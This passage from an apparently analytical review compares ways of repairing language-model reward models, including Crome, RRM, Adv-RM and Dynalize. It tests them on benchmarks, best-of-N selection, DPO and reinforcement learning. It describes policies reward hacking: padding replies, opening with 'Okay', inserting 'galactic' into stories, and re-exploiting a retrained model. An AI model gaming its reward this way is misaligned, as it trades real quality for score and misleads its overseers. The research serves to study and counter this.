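The RM-Bench gains also don't clearly show that the edit preserved general ability. Liu, Bo and colleagues used RM-Bench results to help choose the strength of each edit, much as Bukharin and colleagues used RewardBench to choose checkpoints. They also tested only the hard comparisons. A reward model that had merely started scoring elaborate answers lower would improve on these and get worse on the easy ones. This is a real possibility because the edits reverse the targeted preferences, which overlap with style. The average cosine similarity between HARVE's directions and a direction for longer, more elaborate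 answers was 0.40, where 0 means no overlap and 1 means identical directions.

### Why a category might lose

Chance is enough to explain any single drop in Chat, but it explains the whole pattern less well. Chat may drop so often partly because its scores are already near the maximum. If a model got 348 of 358 answers right and the added pairs flipped 1% of its verdicts at random, it would lose about 3.5 correct answers and gain 0.1. That is nearly the size of Adv-RM's drop, and it could happen even if the exploits taught the model nothing false about ordinary conversation.

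Overfitting to narrow data is a better-supported explanation when the added pairs make up a large part of the training data. RM-Mistral's drops in score under the 3:1 mixture fit this explanation, as does the harm from too many adversarial pairs in Adv-RM. The clearest case is REFORM, where fine-tuning on the corrected pairs alone reduced accuracy on one dataset to about chance. Mixing in ordinary pairs seems to prevent most of this damage.

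RRM's loss in Reasoning may have a related cause. Liu and colleagues suggest that spurious features affect maths and code less, and that other rewards, such as checks against known answers, may suit them better. This could explain why RRM did not improve the Reasoning score, but not why it lowered it. Their 700,000 original pairs came from eight sources, and about a fifth of the source examples came from UltraInteract, a collection of reasoning problems. After augmentation, the original pairs made up only 29% of the training set. Most of the rest taught the reward model to recognise irrelevant answers, which helps little in finding an error in a proof. RRM caused no such loss with UltraFeedback, where the same Gemma model started from a much lower Reasoning score. Nobody has directly tested whether the smaller share of original reasoning pairs caused the loss, for example by keeping that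 share constant.

A repair can also remove a cue that was partly useful. In Chat, where one answer is clearly weaker, the better answer may often be the more detailed one, even though length and formatting do not themselves make an answer better. In Chat-Hard, many rejected answers look good but miss the instruction. A reward model that stopped relying on appearance would then lose a little in Chat and gain in Chat-Hard, as Crome did in all six settings. Crome was also slightly less accurate than the ordinary pairwise model on held-out UltraFeedback pairs, but RRM was more accurate than both, so this evidence is mixed.

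RM-Bench is a better test because it varies style separately from content. DynaCF improved accuracy on RM-Bench's hard comparisons with almost no loss on the easy ones, so a reward model can rely less on style with little loss of accuracy where style is a reliable guide.

Wu and colleagues' paraphrase penalty lowered accuracy on unaltered items in all four categories. The largest drop was in Safety, where a small change in wording can make a harmless answer dangerous.

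## Whether the gains hold when a policy is trained against the reward model

A repaired reward model can do well on RewardBench and still fail as a training signal. Several teams have optimised against their repaired models, using methods from picking the best of four answers to running hundreds of steps of reinforcement learning. The repairs usually helped, but there are fewer results for stronger optimisation, and in one recent experiment a policy still hacked the repaired model.

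### Picking the best of N answers

Srivastava and colleagues used Gemma-2-9B-IT to generate N answers to each of the 2,985 RewardBench prompts and had each reward model pick the best one. GPT-4 then compared the picks. The table shows the results for Crome against RRM.

| N | Crome wins | RRM wins | Ties | Crome's share of decided comparisons |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 28.0% | 14.1% | 57.8% | 66.5% |
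| 8 | 34.4% | 17.2% | 48.5% | 66.7% |
| 16 | 41.1% | 20.4% | 38.5% | 66.9% |
| 32 | 45.5% | 22.0% | 32.5% | 67.4% |

A larger N matters because the samples are more likely to include rare answers. If 2% of a policy's answers contain some feature that the reward model overrates, the chance that at least one sample contains it is 8% with four samples and 48% with 32. Crome's lead grew from 14 to 23 points as N increased, which Srivastava and colleagues take as a sign that it also resists rare spurious features. A repair that fixed only common faults should have lost its lead.

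The last column, calculated from the others, supports only the weaker conclusion that Crome kept its advantage as N grew but hardly extended it among decided comparisons. Crome won about two thirds of those at every N, and its overall lead grew because ties became rarer. Ties would become rarer with any two reward models, since they seldom pick the same answer out of 32. Even best-of-32 applies only mild optimization pressure, about 2.5 nats of KL divergence. Crome also won 66% to 67% of decided comparisons against the ordinary reward model, so RRM may have been no better than the ordinary model here, although the team did not compare those two directly.

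The safety results are less favourable. WildGuardTest contains harmful prompts, on which an attack succeeds if the policy complies, and benign prompts, which the policy should not refuse. Between N = 2 and N = 32, attack success rose from 32.8% to 42.1% with the ordinary reward model, from 32.5% to 41.7% with RRM and from 32.2% to 39.4% with Crome. Refusals of benign prompts fell slightly with all three. Crome's advantage grew with N, as Srivastava and colleagues emphasise, but selecting with Crome still made the answers less safe, despite its strong Safety score on RewardBench. The rise in attack success was about a quarter smaller with Crome than with the ordinary model.

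On GSM8K, a set of school maths problems, Crome was more accurate than both other models for N up to 16, but all the accuracies were between roughly 85% and 89%.

The original RRM paper shows a benefit that clearly grows with selection. Liu and colleagues used AlpacaEval 2, in which a language model compares answers to open-ended prompts with GPT-4's answers. Its length-controlled win rate uses a regression to remove the influence of length on the judge. Moving from best-of-8 to best-of-64 raised this rate from 36.9% to 40.5% with the ordinary reward model and from 47.7% to 62.8% with RRM. The raw win rates at best-of-64 were much closer, at 57.6% and 63.0%. The answers RRM selected averaged 1,770 characters, compared with about 3,000 for the ordinary model, so much of RRM's advantage came from reaching similar quality with less text.

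### Offline training on the reward model's choices

Direct preference optimisation (DPO) changes the policy's weights, but it uses the reward model only to label data beforehand. Liu and colleagues had Gemma-2-9B-IT write five answers to each prompt. The reward model compared all ten possible pairs, and the best and worst answers became a training pair. With $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$ as the starting policy, the loss on a pair is

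$$-\log\sigma\left(\beta\log\frac{\pi(y_w\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_w\mid x)} - \beta\log\frac{\pi(y_l\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_l\mid x)}\right)$$

The loss falls as the policy makes the better answer more likely relative to the worse one, measured against the starting policy.

This tests how well the reward model scores ordinary answers, because every answer it scores comes from the policy before training. The policy can learn a bias from the labels and may even show it more strongly than the samples did. But it isn't rewarded for finding a new exploit, since the reward model never scores its later answers. DPO results therefore can't show how long a reward model would hold up against a policy that searches for its errors.

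Replacing the ordinary reward model with RRM raised the trained policy's MT-Bench score from 7.27 to 8.31 and its length-controlled win rate on AlpacaEval 2 from 33.5% to 52.5%. MT-Bench is a set of two-turn conversations scored out of ten. Srivastava and colleagues later ran a similar experiment with their own reward models. The table gives both teams' AlpacaEval 2 results. ODIN is a reward model with a separate output for length, which can be left out when training the policy.

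| Experiment | Reward model | Length-controlled win rate | Raw win rate | Average length |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Liu and colleagues | Ordinary | 33.5% | 41.1% | 2,416 |
| | ODIN | 48.3% | 37.1% | 1,559 |
| | RRM | 52.5% | 43.3% | 1,723 |
| Srivastava and colleagues | Ordinary | 52.4% | 77.7% | 3,572 |
| | ODIN | 41.5% | 38.5% | 1,866 |
| | RRM | 56.2% | 79.6% | 3,774 |
| | Crome | 59.9% | 78.5% | 3,445 |

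In the first experiment, RRM raised the length-controlled win rate by 19 points but the raw win rate by only 2.2. ODIN, which corrects only for length, achieved almost four fifths of RRM's length-controlled gain and did slightly better than RRM on MT-Bench (8.39). So RRM improved the policy mostly by making its responses less long-winded. The evidence that RRM also removed other spurious features is its lead over ODIN on AlpacaEval 2, which was 4.2 points with length control and 6.2 without.

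In the second experiment, RRM raised the length-controlled win rate by only 3.8 points, and the policy's answers became slightly longer instead of 29% shorter as in the first. The two teams trained their reward models on different preference data, and the 700,000 mixed pairs in the first experiment may have contained more length bias for RRM to remove. Crome's length-controlled win rate was 3.7 points higher than RRM's, but its raw win rate was 1.1 points lower.

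### Reinforcement learning against adversarially trained models

In reinforcement learning, the reward model keeps scoring the policy's new answers, so the policy can find an error and exploit it further at every step. Bukharin and colleagues used reinforcement learning to train Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct against Adv-RM, an ordinary reward model and RRM. They also tried two ensembles of reward models, one using the average score and the other subtracting a penalty for disagreement between the models.

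In an artificial setting, where a larger reward model stood in for human judgement, Adv-RM's policies matched or beat all the others in true score and showed little reward hacking, though the best score that any policy reached during training improved only slightly. With real preference data, two language models and a separate reward model judged the policies' answers to 128 held-out prompts. Adv-RM kept the policy ahead of its starting point for two to three times as many steps as the ordinary reward model did. RRM was a strong competitor, but training with it was less stable. The two methods can be combined, since Adv-RM adds exploits to the training data and RRM adds swapped answers.

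The policy trained against the ordinary reward model was at its best after about 50 steps in the artificial setting and 80 with real data. A developer who could recognise that point could stop there and lose little by not using Adv-RM. Adv-RM is useful in practice because it gives developers a wider margin for error in deciding when to stop if they can't measure true quality during training.

Achieving that margin takes three times the compute. Training an ordinary reward model takes 32 GPU-hours and training a policy takes 192, and each of Adv-RM's two rounds adds another 32 for a new reward model and 192 for an adversary. Counterfactual pairs are much cheaper. Srivastava and colleagues estimate that generating Crome's rewrites costs about $120, counting only the rewriting model's output, compared with $300 to train an RRM model. RRM has no rewriting cost.

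Tamber and colleagues tested their combined method, which penalises a reward model for scoring damaged copies of an answer above the original. They trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct against an ordinary reward model and against versions with medium and strong adversarial training, using two settings of the KL penalty. Gemini 3 Flash compared the resulting policies' answers to about 1,800 prompts, judging each pair in both orders. Policies trained against the adversarially trained reward models won about 46% of comparisons with the ordinary reward model's policies and lost 39% to 43%. These differences are modest but statistically significant.

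The robust reward models' policies also drifted less from the starting policy. This could be because those reward models gave the policy less to learn from, but that would not explain why the judge preferred the answers. Doubling the KL penalty also restrains drift, but it lowered the average score of the ordinary reward model's policy against the untrained model from 0.29 to 0.21. With strong adversarial training of the reward model, the policy scored 0.34 at the original penalty and 0.32 at the doubled one.

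The strongly trained reward model had a worse loss on held-out preference pairs than the ordinary one, yet its policies were better, and about as good as those from the medium version. A developer choosing between reward models by held-out loss would have picked the wrong one. Still, the study gives only indirect evidence about reward hacking. The ordinary reward model's policy also beat the untrained model, by 55.5% to 39.2% at the weaker KL penalty, so there is no sign that this policy had begun to get worse overall. The comparison shows that robust reward models produced better policies by the end of these runs, but not that they would delay a collapse in policy quality.

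### A repaired model that a policy hacked again

Baldo and colleagues trained policies until hacking was visible, then tried to repair the reward model with what they had found. The policy, a Qwen3.5 model with 35 billion parameters, played a counsellor, writing the next reply in a conversation with a patient. Its reward model was trained on about 30,000 pairs based on clinical psychologists' preferences. The team measured true quality with MindEval, a benchmark in which one language model plays 50 different patients and another rates each conversation from 1 to 6. As the reward model's score rose, the MindEval score first improved and then fell.

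The policy had developed habits such as asking several questions at once and restating the patient's words at length. The share of replies that began with "Okay" rose from almost none to about 60%. The team built new training pairs from answers the policy had written to the same prompt. The chosen answer showed none of the listed habits and scored in the top quarter under the original reward model, while the rejected answer showed at least one. The team added about 15,000 of these pairs to the original 30,000 in the training data.

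Accuracy on the ordinary test set barely changed, from 78.48% to 78.61%. As a new policy trained against the retrained reward model, its MindEval scores rose and then fell while its reward kept rising. Baldo and colleagues report that the habits found in this run were mostly different from the earlier ones, and conclude that a policy is likely to find new exploits after each correction.

In their published lists, however, about half of the 15 new habits, by a rough count, have a close counterpart among the original 20. "Stacked multi-part questions" appears in both lists under the same title, and the new list also includes restating the patient's words and offering a menu of options. So part of the failure may be that retraining did not remove the targeted habits, rather than that the policy moved on to new ones. Two of the new entries do look like side effects of the retraining. They describe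 replies that are too short or empty, such as a bare "Night.", whereas most of the original habits were forms of padding. If padding appeared mainly in rejected answers, the reward model could have learned to favour brevity too strongly, just as one-sided pairs caused overcorrection in the study of five biases.

### Penalties written during training

The alternative that Baldo and colleagues propose, Dynalize, leaves the reward model unchanged and corrects the reward as the policy trains. Every five steps, a language model examines 32 recent answers along with their scores. It looks for undesirable behaviour in the answers that training is about to reinforce and can add one new penalty to a list, provided the behaviour appears in answers to at least two prompts. A smaller model then checks every answer against the whole list. The reward is

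$$r_t(x,y) = r(x,y) - 0.5\,n_t(x,y)$$

where $n_t$ is the number of current penalties that apply to the answer. An answer that scores 1.5 but triggers two penalties therefore earns 0.5. A penalty leaves the list once none of the sampled answers trigger it.

The team also tested Dynalize on short stories, with a public reward model and EQ-Bench's creative writing test, which scores from 0 to 100. Late-training results here are averages over steps 150 to 200.

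| Task | Reward | Benchmark, best checkpoint | Benchmark, late in training | Reward model's score, late in training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Counselling | Reward model alone | 3.69 | 3.39 | 1.00 |
| | Dynalize | 3.92 | 3.84 | 0.92 |
| Stories | Reward model alone | 58.9 | 56.0 | 12.19 |
| | Dynalize | 62.1 | 60.8 | 10.93 |

Stopping at the best checkpoint would have closed about two thirds of the late-training gap in counselling and 60% of it in stories, but Dynalize also raised the peak score. Its scores still slipped after that peak. By the end of training, replies from the policy trained on the reward model alone averaged more than four of the listed habits, compared with fewer than two under Dynalize. Nearly all of the stories written without penalties contained the word "galactic", whatever the prompt.

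Half of the decline in counselling came from one of MindEval's five criteria, which covers whether language is natural and free of repeated phrases or templates. Dynalize's largest gain, 1.14 points, was on the same criterion. The penalties and the benchmark therefore partly measure the same thing, but Dynalize also led on the other four criteria, by 0.19 to 0.35 points. The same model wrote the penalties and judged MindEval, but the late gaps were at least as large with two other judges. Dynalize also outperformed the reward model alone when the team used the retrained version.

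The method can only penalize a habit after it appears in the policy's answers, and checking every answer adds computation to training. It also relies on a language model to determine what counts as a fault, much as repairs for named biases rely on a person.

### Why the results differ

Adv-RM's success and the failed retraining conflict less than they seem to, because the two teams measured different outcomes. Bukharin and colleagues measured how long a policy stayed better than its starting point. Baldo and colleagues looked at whether quality eventually fell, but did not analyse whether it fell later with the retrained reward model. A repair could keep a policy above its starting point for longer and still not prevent an eventual fall in quality.

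At the exact optimum of the standard training objective, the probability of an answer is proportional to $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)\,e^{r(x,y)/\beta}$. If some habit adds $\delta$ to the score and is otherwise unrelated to it, training multiplies the odds of that habit by $e^{\delta/\beta}$. With $\beta = 0.02$, a bonus of 0.1 would take a habit from 1% of answers to 60%. A repair that halved the bonus would hold the habit to 11%, but halving $\beta$ as well would bring it back to 60%. Shrinking an error therefore lets a policy train harder before the damage appears, but preventing the damage requires removing the error entirely.

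Habits like opening with "Okay" are especially hard to remove completely. Baldo and colleagues describe them as harmless in a single reply and a problem only when most replies have them. The correct label for two replies that differ only in such a habit is therefore a tie, but the new pairs from Baldo and colleagues mark the reply with the habit as rejected. Training the reward model on whole conversations, which include the policy's earlier replies, did not prevent the decline either. Gibberish and missing punctuation, the kinds of exploit that Adv-RM finds, are faults in any single answer, so they should be easier to correct with rejected examples.

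How the teams selected their pairs probably mattered too. Adv-RM keeps a pair only if the target reward model ranks it wrongly. The counselling pairs had no such requirement, and their chosen answers already had high scores, so the original reward model may have ranked many of them correctly. A reward model learns little from pairs it already ranks correctly, and 15,000 of them could have less effect than 1,000 that it ranks wrongly. The counselling study does not report how well the retrained model ranked held-out pairs of this kind, which would show whether it had learned the intended preference.

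The counselling experiment also used only one round of retraining, whereas Adv-RM worked best with two. Nobody has tested whether a second or third round would have helped in counselling. Optimization pressure also differed between the two experiments. The counselling policy had about four times as many parameters as Adv-RM's and trained for 200 steps, with 512 answers per step.

The counselling result rests on private conversations and a proprietary reward model, so outsiders cannot repeat it. Its main comparison also uses only one training run for each method. The Adv-RM experiments used general instructions and much smaller policies. In all of these experiments, language models or other reward models judged the trained policies, not human raters. Those judges can make the same mistakes as the reward model under test, as Llama 405B seemed to on some of Adv-RM's attacks.
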